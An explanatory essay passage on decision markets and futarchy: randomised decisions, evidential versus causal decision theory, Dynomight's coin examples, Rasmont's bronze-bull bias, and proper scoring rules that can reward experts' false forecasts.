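The most reliable remedy is to decide some cases at random. In a 2006 article, Hanson imagined a decision maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to choose the action. Traders bet on what will happen if the dice show two ones and the coin picks a given action. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the state of the firm, the prices would be 100 and 105.

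This assumes that the decision maker will obey the coin and that people will trade in a market that is nearly always cancelled. Two ones come up once in 36 rolls on average, and the coin then picks a particular action half the time, so each bet has a 1 in 72 chance of counting. With a one-month wait and 4 per cent interest, the formula for the cost of tied-up money implies that no one would correct a mispricing smaller than 24 per cent. Cheaper ways of posting money and a larger reward for the rare bets that count would both help.

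Hanson later proposed a milder form for futarchy, in which the system would randomly reject, say, 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. He chose random rejection because cancelling a good change at random usually does less harm than making a bad one at random. In an advisory market, the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. Suppose chance overrules 5 per cent of the board's dismissals in the first example, but the "keep" bets count every case in which the incumbent stays. Most of those cases are still the board's own choices, so the "keep" price falls only from 112.7 to 111.6, when the right figure is 100.

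If the "keep" bets count only after a random rejection, the difference between the two prices equals the true effect. A random rejection can happen only when the board wanted a dismissal, and in those cases the firm has an 11 per cent chance of being in the good state. The "keep" price is then 84.4 and the "dismiss" price is still 89.4, a difference of 5. Both prices are far from the firm's average value, but their difference can guide the decision because both now apply to cases in which the board wanted a dismissal.

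A very close election is almost a random choice of president, so Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is nearly tied. These bets assume that whatever decides a close race is unrelated to the outcome being bet on, and that a narrow win has the same consequences as a clear one. Dynomight doubts the second assumption. If one candidate would dispute a narrow defeat, riots might follow, and the bets would make the winner look more dangerous than they would be after a comfortable win.

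### Evidential and causal decision theory

These remedies all assume that a decision maker should want to know the causal effect, but philosophers disagree about this. Under causal decision theory, an agent should chothe action with the highest expected outcome when the action is imposed from outside, E[x | do(A)]. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected outcome given that the agent takes it, E[x | A], which is the kind of expectation a conditional price estimates.

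In the first example, evidential theory recommends dismissing the incumbent once the board takes into account the state of the firm, which it has seen. Given the good state, the board expects 120 if it keeps the incumbent and 125 if it does not. The price of 112.7 is evidence about the firm for traders who watch the board from outside, but the board learns nothing new about the firm from its own decision. Much of the trouble with advisory markets is therefore not a dispute between the two theories.

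Newcomb's problem does separate them. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. The expected winnings, given each choice, are:

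- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential theorist takes only the closed box, while a causal theorist takes both because the money is already there or it isn't. If p is the chance that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for any p.

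In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Suppose a futarchy faces the two boxes and opens one market for each choice. Bets in the "closed box only" market count only if the futarchy takes that box alone, and in 99 per cent of those cases it finds a million dollars, so the price should approach $990,000. The price in the "both boxes" market should approach $11,000, so under the max rule the futarchy takes only the closed box. This holds whichever decision theory the traders themselves accept. A causal theorist who thought the closed box had a 50 per cent chance of being full, whatever the choice, might pay $501,000 in the "both boxes" market, but would lose $490,000 on average when the futarchy took both.

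*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) reaches a similar result for a simpler agent that repeats whichever action has been followed by the best results. If such an agent plays Newcomb's game many times, it will average about $990,000 after taking one box and $11,000 after taking two, so it will settle on one box without using any theory of causes.

Evidential theorists often ask their opponents, the causal theorists, why they are not rich if they are so clever. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that evidential theorists tend to end up far richer in Newcomb's problem, but denies that this vindicates their theory, because the success does not carry over to other problems. Wolfgang Schwarz compares the argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes,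 evidential and causal theory both recommend taking both boxes. Agents who would take only one generally find a million dollars in it, so evidential theory also fails if theories are judged by how rich their followers become.

The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential theorists of "managing the news", or choosing an action because it would be a good sign and not because it would do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, 2024) think that Lewis was right about the theory but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, because other theories also recommend taking one box. One of these is functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017), which treats the agent as choosing the result of a decision procedure that the predictor has also worked through. It therefore recommends taking one box without treating every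 correlation as a reason to act.

A decision maker may not need to settle whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who thinks causal theory much more likely to be right should still follow evidential theory when the two conflict. They reason that more may be at stake if evidential theory is true, since one person's choice is then also evidence about what many similar people will choose. The argument depends on how many such people there are and on whether it makes sense to compare stakes across rival theories.

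Firms try to predict what governments will do, much as the predictor in Newcomb's problem tries to predict a person's choice. Suppose a government has promised not to tax new factories, and firms build them only if they expect it to keep its word. Once the factories are standing, a tax would raise money without reducing their number, so causal theory recommends the tax, leaving aside the government's reputation. But if firms predict well, few factories will usually exist when a government is about to impose the tax. The price of national income conditional on the tax would therefore be low, and a futarchy would keep the promise. Some people will see this as support for evidential theory, while others will object that the government has given up revenue it could have raised without losing any factories.

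Traders may also change the world to fit their bets. In 2017, Abram Demski, who works on decision theory and AI alignment, proposed a fix for this problem while considering how to make a futarchy serve its citizens' interests. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a disaster costs 10 cents, a person who can cause the disaster gains nine times their stake. A person who can prevent it has to pay 90 cents for the opposite contract and gains only 11 per cent. Demski would require the first person to deposit an extra 80 cents and would lend the second person the same amount. The first then pays 90 cents and gets back $1.80 if the disaster happens. The second pays 10 cents and gets back 20 cents if it doesn't, but owes 80 cents if it does. Each can now double their money. The fix also reduces the reward for honestly spotting a risk that everyone else has missed, and it doesn't affect the choice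 between evidential and causal decision theory, because the price is still conditional on the action.

When Dynomight returned to the argument in 2025, Hanson replied that bets and decisions should use the same conditional, but he declined to choose one. He expects traders to settle on whichever estimate of "the outcome if A" wins bets, and thinks a decision maker should use that estimate too.

This position is workable in Newcomb's problem. If the bets count when the agent makes its own choice, taking one box has the higher price, in line with evidential theory. If they count only when a coin makes the choice, and the predictor can't foresee the coin, taking both boxes is priced $1,000 higher, in line with causal theory. A decision maker can choose the contract that matches its theory. But in the example of the firm, shareholders who used the same conditional as the traders would still keep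 the wrong chief executive. The 89.4 is the firm's expected value given that an informed board dismisses the incumbent, and the shareholders would be acting without the board's information.

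## What happens when the market price makes the decision

A board that has to follow the prices cannot use its own information to decide. In the chief executive example, if traders know nothing about the firm's state, the conditional prices under a binding rule would be 100 for keeping the executive and 105 for dismissal, so the firm would make the right choice.

If the decision depends only on the closing prices, anyone who can see those prices already knows which action will follow, so they learn nothing more about the firm when it does. A conditional price at the close should therefore equal the expected outcome of imposing the action.

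The argument assumes that the price affects the outcome only through the decision. One commenter imagines a box that someone fills with $1 million only if the market favours leaving it shut. Bets on opening the box are worth $1 million while the market favours leaving it shut, and nothing once the market favours opening it, so no price is stable. The bank with a $5 trigger also had no stable price.

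A more common difficulty is that people trade before the market closes. Someone who buys on Monday doesn't know what other traders will learn by Friday, and her bet will count only if what they learn favours the action.

### Coins that the market may or may not flip

Dynomight developed this objection in 2025 using a series of examples about coins. A trader thinks a bent coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, so she should pay 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. In a conditional version of the bet, a computer scans the coin after she buys and works out its true chance of heads. If that chance is above one half, the bet goes ahead. Otherwise, she gets her money back.

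If she thinks the true chance of heads is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent, the contract is now worth 60 cents, because the scan cancels the bet if the chance is 20 per cent. In general, the fair price is the average chance of heads among coins that pass the scan. That price is always more than 50 cents, even if she thinks this coin will probably fail the scan.

Dynomight then replaces the scanner with a market. The bet goes ahead only if the price closes above 50 cents. Other traders may know things about the coin that she doesn't, so a high closing price would be good news, and she should again pay more than 40 cents. A crowd judges the coin less accurately than a computer scanner does, and Dynomight later estimated that she should pay probably less than 10 cents extra.

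A reader found it strange that if everyone in the market reasons this way, they could all bid the price up without anyone having examined the coin. Dynomight answered that traders nearly always have different information, so each would learn something from the closing price. That seems right, but the extra amount is justified only if someone is actually examining the coin.

Inflated prices matter mainly when they give a worse action the highest price, as they do in Dynomight's next example. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it lands heads. The coin with the higher closing price is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded.

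A contract on coin A is worth 60 cents. A contract on coin B can be worth much more, because traders who discover that it always lands heads will bid it up, and traders who discover the opposite will bid it down and trigger a refund. They don't have to be very good at this. If the market picks coin B with probability h when it always lands heads and t when it always lands tails, the contract is worth

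0.59h ÷ (0.59h + 0.41t).

This exceeds 60 cents once h is more than about 4 per cent larger than t. A trader who wants to make money will then pay more for the coin she thinks is worse.

### Why changing the payouts does not help

Dynomight proved that no payment formula can fix this in a single market that refunds all bets when the closing price is below a fixed cut-off. If x is the price the trader paid, y is the closing price, z is the outcome and c is the cut-off, the payment f(x, y, z) can be anything when y is at least c, but must equal x when y is below c.

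Suppose two traders both think there is an even chance that the market will flip the coin, and a 60 per cent chance of heads if it does. They disagree only about how often the coin would have landed heads in the cases where the market doesn't flip it. One thinks 20 per cent and the other thinks 50 per cent, so their overall estimates are 40 and 55 per cent. But both traders get their money back if the coin isn't flipped, so under any formula they expect the same payment from the same bid. No formula can therefore lead one of them to bid 40 cents and the other 55.

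Dynomight's original proof assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome when the bets counted. A reader, Baram Sosis, noticed that this was not enough. For example, a payment might depend on the square of the outcome, and two beliefs with the same average outcome can give different averages for its square. The corrected proof assumes that the traders agree on the joint distribution of closing prices and outcomes when the bets count. This correction doesn't weaken the conclusion, because Dynomight is free to choose which beliefs to compare.

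The theorem assumes a fixed cut-off, but in a market with two coins the cut-off for one is the price of the other. Dynomight thinks the proof extends to a moving cut-off, though another reader replied that it would then prove the wrong thing. A decision maker needs the best action to have the highest price, even if prices differ from the traders' overall estimates, and the theorem does not show that the ranking will be wrong. It also doesn't apply if the decision maker sometimes acts at random, since some bets would then count even when the price was low.

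### Bolton Bailey's experiment

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, ran a real market on the two coins. Everyone knew the odds for both coins and that an announcement 24 hours before the close would reveal which kind of trick coin B was. The coin with the higher price would then be flipped.

Traders quickly bid coin B up to about 90 per cent, far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. Another user opened derivative markets to try to correct the prices, but the discrepancy remained. It disappeared after the announcement, and the closing prices reflected the coins' real chances.

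Hanson drew a decision tree for this market. It allows for a probability α that the market picks the wrong coin after the announcement, whichever kind coin B turns out to be. The fair price of coin B before the announcement is then

0.59(1 − α) ÷ [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

The price is $1 if there are no mistakes and 96 cents if mistakes happen 5 per cent of the time. A price of 90 cents is consistent with traders expecting a mistake about 14 per cent of the time, though they were trading with play money and may have had other reasons to stop there.

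The early prices were badly wrong as estimates of coin B's chances, but the procedure worked well. It picked coin B if that coin always landed heads and coin A otherwise, so the chance of heads was 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, or 83.6 per cent. Ignoring the market and flipping coin A would have given a 60 per cent chance. The early prices could have hurt only someone who acted on them before the announcement.

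Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which that can happen. Each day someone draws a random whole number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once and the leading coin is the one to flip. If it is 2, an announcement reveals the nature of coin B. Any other number changes nothing. The close and the announcement are equally likely to come first, which gives four cases:

| What comes first | Coin B always lands | Probability | Result for a coin B contract |
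|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Heads | 0.295 | Pays $1 |
| Close | Tails | 0.205 | Pays nothing |
| Announcement | Heads | 0.295 | Pays $1 |
| Announcement | Tails | 0.205 | Refund |

The contract counts in the first three cases, which have a total probability of 0.795, and pays in two of them, which have a probability of 0.59. Its fair price is therefore 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. Coin B has the higher price until an announcement, so if the market closes first, coin B is flipped, although coin A would be the better choice.

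That mistake has little effect here. It lowers the chance of heads by 1 percentage point in half of all cases, which reduces the overall chance from 71.8 to 71.3 per cent. But the effect is small only because Dynomight chose two nearly equal coins. Coin B would still be worth slightly more than 60 cents if it had only a 43 per cent chance of always landing heads. Flipping it before an announcement would then lower the chance of heads by 17 percentage points, and the overall chance would be 60.1 per cent instead of 68.6, eliminating nearly all the benefit of the announcement.

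If coin B were worse still, neither coin could stay ahead. With coin A ahead, bets on coin B would count only after good news and be worth a dollar, so people would buy them. Once coin B was ahead, those bets would be worth less than 60 cents, so people would sell them.

The damage is limited, however. As long as coin B's price is correct and higher than coin A's, coin B does better than coin A on average in the cases where the market picks it. The decision maker may lose some or all of the value of the news, but won't do worse than someone who always flips coin A.

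### The trader who changes the decision

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, replied to Dynomight under the username So8res. He accepted that people may overpay for an action that looks unlikely to be chosen. For example, before scans, amputating a cancer patient's leg might have a 1 per cent chance of being the best treatment. A trader can pay a high price to bet on amputation with little risk, because the bet will probably count only if the scans favour amputation.

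But someone has to bid an action's price above the others, and Soares argues that this person cannot assume that somebody else has found good news about it. A trader who accidentally bid the 40 per cent coin up from 40 to 51 cents, five minutes before the close, should sell rather than infer from the new price that the coin must be better than they thought. Soares concludes that the prices of unlikely actions may be wrong, but that the argument gives no reason to distrust the market's choice of the best one.

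Dynomight agrees that a trader who knows she is the last to bid should bid what she believes. The trouble is knowing that. Take someone who pays 61 cents for coin B and thereby moves it ahead of coin A. If no news can arrive before the close, she loses 2 cents on average, as Soares says. If the close and an announcement are equally likely to come first, her expected profit is

0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.295 × 0.39 = 0.105,

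or about 10 cents, even though her own purchase has put the worse coin in the lead. His reply therefore protects the decision when traders know that nothing more will come out, and fails in the version with random closing.

Hanson makes the same distinction. He agrees that the prices in both of Dynomight's markets are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake, but he blames the bias on information arriving between the price and the decision, which he had long warned against.

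His remedy for an uncertain date, repeated markets with a "wait" option, would work for the random closing. Bets on "coin B today" would count only if the market picked coin B before any announcement, so they would be worth 59 cents, against 60 for "coin A today". Waiting would be worth about 72 cents, because the announcement has an even chance of coming before a forced choice. The market would wait, and if the draw forced a choice that day, it would correctly pick coin A.

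But the draw produces a close or an announcement after 15 days on average, so people would have to trade in about 45 markets, nearly all of which would end in refunds. A short trading period before the decision makes the bias smaller but doesn't rule it out, because a trader may do her own research and reveal the result only by trading in the final minutes. If traders respond by waiting for each other, as Dynomight fears, the period may also begin with very few trades. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson writes that theory is of limited help with such problems and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments on how to turn a history of conditional prices into a decision.

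The blogger Scott Alexander suggested another remedy in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. He keeps the conditional markets and adds a second set that pays according to their prices on the eve of the decision. In his example, electing a Democratic president would add 3 percentage points more to GDP than electing a Republican, whatever else happens. There is also a 25 per cent chance that someone strikes oil, which would help the economy and raise the Republican's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. Today's conditional prices would put GDP growth at 5.3 per cent under the Democrat and 3.9 per cent under the Republican, a difference of 1.4 points. By election eve everyone will know whether anyone has struck oil, so bets on the election-eve prices would give 6.25 and 3.25 per cent, which is the correct difference of 3 points.

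The same method would have ranked Bailey's coins correctly. Coin B was going to close at either $1 or nothing, so a bet on its closing price was worth 59 cents, against 60 for coin A. But some bias would remain in the election if voters act on things no trader can see even on the last day, such as how their own businesses are doing. The method also looks fragile when the prices make the decision. Bets on the losing coin are refunded, so people can move its closing price without risking much money, provided they don't move it into the lead. With random closing, the method wouldn't work at all, because coin B might close at 74 cents.

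A proposer might even create uncertainty on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a crypto organisation that approves a proposal if its token would be worth at least 2 per cent more with the proposal than without it. Someone asks for $600,000 to run a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million if the exchange joins, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and $100,000 if it doesn't. Approving the campaign before finding out would lose $280,000 on average. But if traders expect it to pass only after good news about the exchange, they should price the token as though the campaign will bring a net gain of $600,000, just enough to reach the 2 per cent hurdle.

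The post concedes that this overstates the effect, because the campaign will sometimes pass without the exchange, and traders should allow for that. With these figures, if the campaign also passed in 5 per cent of the cases without the exchange, its average gain when it passed would be about $417,000, too little to reach the hurdle. With no hurdle, it could pass in up to 30 per cent of those cases before its average gain fell to zero. A hurdle therefore seems a fairly good defence against this trick.

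Well-informed traders are a less reliable safeguard against bad decisions. A trader who knows that the campaign is a bad idea can still buy the "if passed" token while it is cheap, with an automatic order to sell just below the price at which the campaign would pass. Her purchase pushes the price in the wrong direction. If the price climbs far enough, she sells at a profit. If it doesn't and the campaign fails, she gets a refund. Either way, she avoids holding the token through a bad campaign. But if the campaign passes because the other token's price falls, her order may never go through.

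### The bronze bull

In all these examples, the news is about the proposal itself. Nicolas Rasmont, another critic of futarchy, argues that traders' own expectations can also produce a misleading correlation, and usually will.

Rasmont imagines a proposal to build a bronze bull in Times Square, ten times taller than the one on Wall Street, for half a billion dollars. The bull would slightly reduce national welfare, but traders might expect a market to approve such a wasteful monument only when the economy is strong. Approval would then be a sign of a strong economy, so the price of welfare conditional on approval could be higher than the price conditional on rejection.

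His model has two states, good times and bad times. Suppose they are equally likely, welfare is 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad, and the bull lowers welfare by 0.05 in both. The market approves the bull with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad.

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good times, given the decision | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected welfare, leaving out the bull's effect | 0.85 | 0.65 |
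| Effect of the bull | −0.05 | 0 |
| Conditional price | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Expected welfare if someone imposes the decision | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The conditional prices favour the bull by 0.15, although it does 0.05 of harm. The difference between the prices is the gap in welfare between good and bad times, multiplied by how much more likely good times are after approval than after rejection, plus the effect of the policy:

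0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.05 = 0.15.

A much weaker correlation would be enough for the prices to favour the bull. If good and bad times are equally likely, this happens as soon as the chance of approval is above 0.55 in good times and below 0.45 in bad times.

A bailout has the opposite problem. Suppose it has a benefit of 0.05, and the market approves it with probability 0.3 in good times and 0.7 in bad times. The price conditional on approval is then 0.70, compared with 0.85 for rejection, so the market rejects a useful policy because approval would look like a sign of crisis.

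The limit on the damage in the coin examples does not apply here. News about coin B did not change the value of coin A, but the state of the economy affects welfare whether or not the market approves the bull. Even when the prices are correct for the bets people are making, welfare falls by 0.05 every time the country builds a bull. A small trader also cannot profit by trading on the bull's causal effect. If she pays 0.75 for a contract conditional on rejection, she loses 0.10 on average, because the market usually rejects the bull when the economy is bad.

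The model's weak point is that Rasmont assumes the 0.7 and 0.3. But if the conditional price is 0.15 higher for approval than for rejection, a market that follows its prices will approve the bull whether the economy is good or bad. Approval would then give no information about the economy, and the price conditional on approval would fall to 0.70.

The bull might still go ahead. If the market always approves it, every bet on rejection is refunded, so traders lose no money by pricing rejection at 0.65 because they believe it would mean bad times. This belief, which Rasmont calls a superstition, could survive even if rejection and bad times were not actually correlated. But the trader Soares describes could exploit it. She could buy contracts conditional on rejection until their price was just above 0.70. The market would then reject the bull, and her contracts would be worth 0.75 on average.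 She would need enough money to hold the price there until the market closed.

The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 can hold only if prices respond to something connected with the economy. Suppose a public report comes out during trading, and is favourable with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad. If the market approves the bull only after a favourable report, the prices of 0.80 and 0.65 are correct before the report. After a favourable report, everyone puts the chance of good times at 0.7, and rejecting the bull would give expected welfare of 0.85. The approval price would stay above the rejection price only if traders still treated rejection as bad news about the economy, even though they had already read the report. Anyone who could push the rejection price just above 0.80 would again make money by stopping the bull.

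Scattered private information makes this bias harder to correct. If only some traders have seen the report, the rest can't tell whether a person selling contracts conditional on approval has bad news about the economy or dislikes the bull. They may lower their estimate of the economy when they should lower their estimate of the bull's value. Rasmont also thinks the bias is worst when information is scattered, which is when a market should be most useful. This is a serious worry, but his model doesn't derive the approval probabilities from people's trades. It shows how a correlation would affect the decision, but not how often traders would create one.

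Rasmont offers a reason for such correlations to last. A trader who learns that bad times are coming will want to bet on it. If approval and rejection are equally likely whatever the state of the economy, she has to tie up money in both markets and will get half of it refunded. If everyone expects rejection in bad times, she can put all her money into the rejection market. But if the market splits each dollar, as in the high street example, the same $100 pays for both bets, so she gains little from that shared expectation. An ordinary market in national welfare would also let her bet on the economy without affecting the decision.

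He makes an exception for crypto organisations, where confidence itself may raise the price of a token. If people buy the token because the market has approved a bronze bull, then the approval caused the price to rise, so the conditional price is the right guide.

Selection can also protect an organisation from bad proposals. A reader of *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recalled someone asking the crypto cooperative Kleros for a developer job, at above the market rate, while it was cutting costs. Hiring this person might have lowered the value of Kleros's token by 1 or 2 per cent. But the reader would have valued the token 5 to 10 per cent lower if the proposal passed, because that would show that Kleros hires people for political reasons. If traders think like this, they will sell and the proposal will fail. The post's author agreed, but pointed out that an organisation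 that keeps the bias for protection also remains vulnerable to people who design their proposals to pass on good news.

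## Why paying experts for accuracy can reward false forecasts

Suppose a decision maker has no private information, commits to the max rule and asks one expert, who knows exactly how likely each action is to succeed. Decision selection bias cannot arise, so honest forecasts would lead to the best action. The expert has no stake in the choice beyond her payment for accuracy. She may still lie, because her forecasts determine which action the decision maker takes. Only the forecast for that action can be checked against an outcome, and she can earn more from some actions than from others.

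The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In a concrete version of their main example, a broadcaster has room for one of two new shows and wants ten million viewers. An expert knows that show A has a 50 per cent chance of reaching that number and show B a 25 per cent chance. The broadcaster will air the show with the higher forecast and pay the expert 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs.

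If she is honest, the broadcaster airs A and she expects 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. Suppose she instead gives A a 20 per cent chance, the figure that Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses for the lie, and tells the truth about B. The broadcaster then airs B, and she expects

0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) = 0.756.

The lie earns her about 8 per cent more and halves the chance of success. Nobody can detect the lie, because A never airs and her forecast for B is exactly right.

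### Why some lies cost nothing

Othman and Sandholm's first theorem is that no deterministic decision rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, has a strictly proper scoring rule. The proof compares two experts who agree that A has a 50 per cent chance. One thinks B has a 25 per cent chance and the other thinks 10 per cent. Whichever of these forecasts an expert reports, the broadcaster airs A and pays according to how A does. Since the experts agree about A, they also agree on the expected payment for each forecast. Strict properness requires each expert to expect more from reporting their own forecast than from reporting the other's, which is impossible if they agree on those payments.

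The proof needs two forecasts that lead to the same choice and differ only in an action that the decision maker won't take. The max rule allows such pairs, and so does every other deterministic rule. Suppose each show's forecast can be 10, 20 or 30 per cent, which gives nine combinations. For each value of A's forecast, there are three combinations that differ only in B's. A rule that avoids such pairs can pick A in at most one of those three, so it can pick A at most three times overall. It can pick B at most three times for the same reason, which leaves at least three combinations in which it can pick neither. With more actions, a finer grid gives the same result.

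Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish between whether a correct forecast exists and whether the forecaster has an incentive to report it. In their example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast is for many Covid-19 cases, which prevents them, and does nothing if the forecast is for few, so cases rise. As with the bank's $5 trigger, no single forecast can be right, but separate forecasts for each action can. However, the theorem implies that the forecaster has no strict incentive to be right about the action the government won't take.

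Othman and Sandholm therefore use a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness, which requires that an honest report earn the expert at least as much as any other report, and more than any report that is wrong about the action the decision maker then takes. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) adjusted the definition to allow for ties. If both shows have a 50 per cent chance, an expert can report 40 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B without losing money, because the broadcaster airs B and her forecast for B is right.

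### Making payment rise with the chance of success

Every symmetric rule, including the logarithmic score, fails even this weaker standard. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so a forecast of 80 per cent followed by success earns the same as a forecast of 20 per cent followed by failure.

For any given report, the expert's expected payment is the average of her payments for success and failure, weighted by their chances, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the true chance of success. If honest reporting maximises her expected payment for a given action, then at each chance of success an honest expert expects the highest payment on any of these lines. Together, these highest payments form a curve that bends upwards. Under a symmetric rule, the curve is the same on both sides of 50 per cent, so its lowest point is in the middle. The expert therefore expects to earn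 more if the broadcaster airs a show with a 25 per cent chance of success than one with a 50 per cent chance, and she can bring this about by understating the better show's chance.

Othman and Sandholm also ruled out a family of asymmetric rules designed by the decision theorist Robert Winkler. These move the lowest point away from 50 per cent but still pay more when failure is nearly certain. A rule that works with the max rule must pay an honest expert more whenever the chance of success is higher. Othman and Sandholm constructed one. If the expert reports p for the action taken, she receives

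- 1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds
- −p² if it fails.

When the true chance is q, her expected payment works out at q² − (p − q)². Honesty earns q², which rises with q.

| True chance of success | Honest expert's expected payment, logarithmic score | Honest expert's expected payment, asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.699 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.5625 |
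| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The expert now expects 0.25 if the broadcaster airs A and at most 0.0625 if it airs B. Overstating B to get it on air doesn't help either, because if she reports 60 per cent for B, she expects 0.0625 − 0.35², a loss of 0.06.

The broadcaster learns which show is better and how likely it is to succeed, but not how far behind the other show is, because the expert can report anything from 0 to 49 per cent for B without affecting her pay. This matters if A costs more to make and the broadcaster wants to know how much the extra money would improve the chance of success.

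Chen and Kash generalised this result. In essence, the more the decision maker prefers an action, the more an honest expert must expect to be paid if it is chosen. One of their examples is a decision maker who wants the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50 per cent. The ordinary quadratic score would suit this decision maker, because it pays most for the most predictable action.

A small change to the decision rule can therefore make a payment that rewarded honesty reward a false forecast instead. The town council in the high street example adopts its plan only if the forecast is at least 0.02 higher with the plan than without it. Suppose an expert expects 81 per cent of shops to have tenants with the plan and 80 per cent without it. If she reports this honestly, the council rejects the plan and she earns 0.80², or 0.640. If she reports 78 per cent without the plan, the council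 adopts it and she expects to earn 0.81², or 0.656. The council can fix this by calculating her pay after a rejection as if the forecast and the result were both 0.02 higher. Honesty then earns her 0.82², or 0.672.

Some decision rules can reward false forecasts no matter how the expert is paid for accuracy. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, cite another of Othman and Sandholm's results, about rules that let the forecast for a third action change the choice between two others. If a forecast for show C can switch the broadcaster from A to B, and C won't air in either case, the expert can get whichever of A and B pays her more by changing her forecast for C, which will never be tested.

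The asymmetric rule also requires the decision maker to say in advance which outcomes are good. This is easy with "success" and "failure", but with many possible outcomes the decision maker has to put a value on each. Hudson sees avoiding this requirement as the main advantage of symmetric rules.

### Why the remedy fails in a market

Chen and colleagues return to the company that must invest in solar or wind energy. The company runs a decision market with the quadratic market scoring rule and will follow the final forecasts. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that wind's figure is right but solar's true chance is only 1/3.

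| Last trader's report | Company invests in | Her expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Solar 1/3, wind 2/5 (honest) | Wind | 0 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | Solar | 2/9 |
| Solar 0.41, wind 2/5 | Solar | 0.21 |

If she is honest, the company invests in wind and cancels her bet on solar, so she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she falsely calls wind worthless, the company invests in solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. Her payment is twice the square of the error she removed, which is 2 × (1/3)², or 2/9. Her lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 40 to 33 per cent.

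The asymmetric rule would only halve her gain, to 1/9. Chen and Kash attribute the problem to how a market scoring rule charges each trader for the previous forecast. She could not affect that charge if there were one unchanging future, but in a decision market it depends on which action the company takes. She therefore wants the company to take the action whose forecast she can improve most, whether or not it is a good action.

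Calling wind worthless is risky unless she is the last to trade. Another trader could move the forecast for wind back to 2/5 and expect to earn 0.32. The company would then invest in wind, and the liar would lose 0.32 on average.

Othman and Sandholm proved that a different lie, exaggerating the worse action, can pay even if many accurate traders follow. Suppose show A has an 80 per cent chance of success and show B has 75 per cent. The market is right about A but gives B only 30 per cent, and it uses the asymmetric rule. A trader who corrects B to 75 per cent earns nothing, because the broadcaster still airs A. If she raises B to 81 per cent, the broadcaster airs B. She gains 0.45² for removing the old error and loses 0.06² for overshooting, which leaves her with about 0.199. (Chen and Kash, who retell the example, put her gain at about 0.15, but the formula gives the higher figure.)

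Suppose a hundred traders follow, all of whom know the true chances. If one of them lowers B below 80 per cent, the broadcaster airs A and cancels the bets on B, so she earns nothing for the correction. She can make about 0.001 by lowering B from 81 to 80.1 per cent, but she loses that too if she goes below 80. B therefore stays ahead. The exaggeration was also safe for the first trader, because she would have got her money back if someone had put A in the lead again.

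Every quasi-strictly proper rule has this weakness. The rule has to pay traders something for moving B from 30 to 75 per cent when B airs, or they would have no reason to be accurate. But the closer the two shows' probabilities are, the less a trader has to overshoot. The cost of overshooting shrinks towards zero, so in some cases the reward must exceed it.

A false forecast can also do harm when one option is clearly better. If A had a 95 per cent chance of success and the market's forecast already reflected this, pushing B's forecast just above A's would cost the trader about 0.04 and still gain her 0.2025. The broadcaster's chance of success would fall by 20 percentage points.

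### Limiting the damage

Othman and Sandholm designed automated market makers, the programs that quote prices, to keep this incentive as small as possible, but they could not remove it. A program can do better than the asymmetric rule if it punishes overshooting more severely. Suppose, for example, that an honest expert's expected payment were proportional to e^(20p). A trader who overshot by 5 percentage points or more would have an expected score of zero or less. She would also have to pay the previous forecast's score, which is positive in expectation if that forecast was too low, so she would lose money overall.

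Under the rule that provides this protection, hardly anyone would research a long shot, because the pay for an honest forecast falls to about a seventh of its previous level with every ten-point drop in the chance of success. The rule also fails when the previous forecast was too high, as it was for solar. A trader can always stop lowering such a forecast just before it loses the lead, as in the third row of the table.

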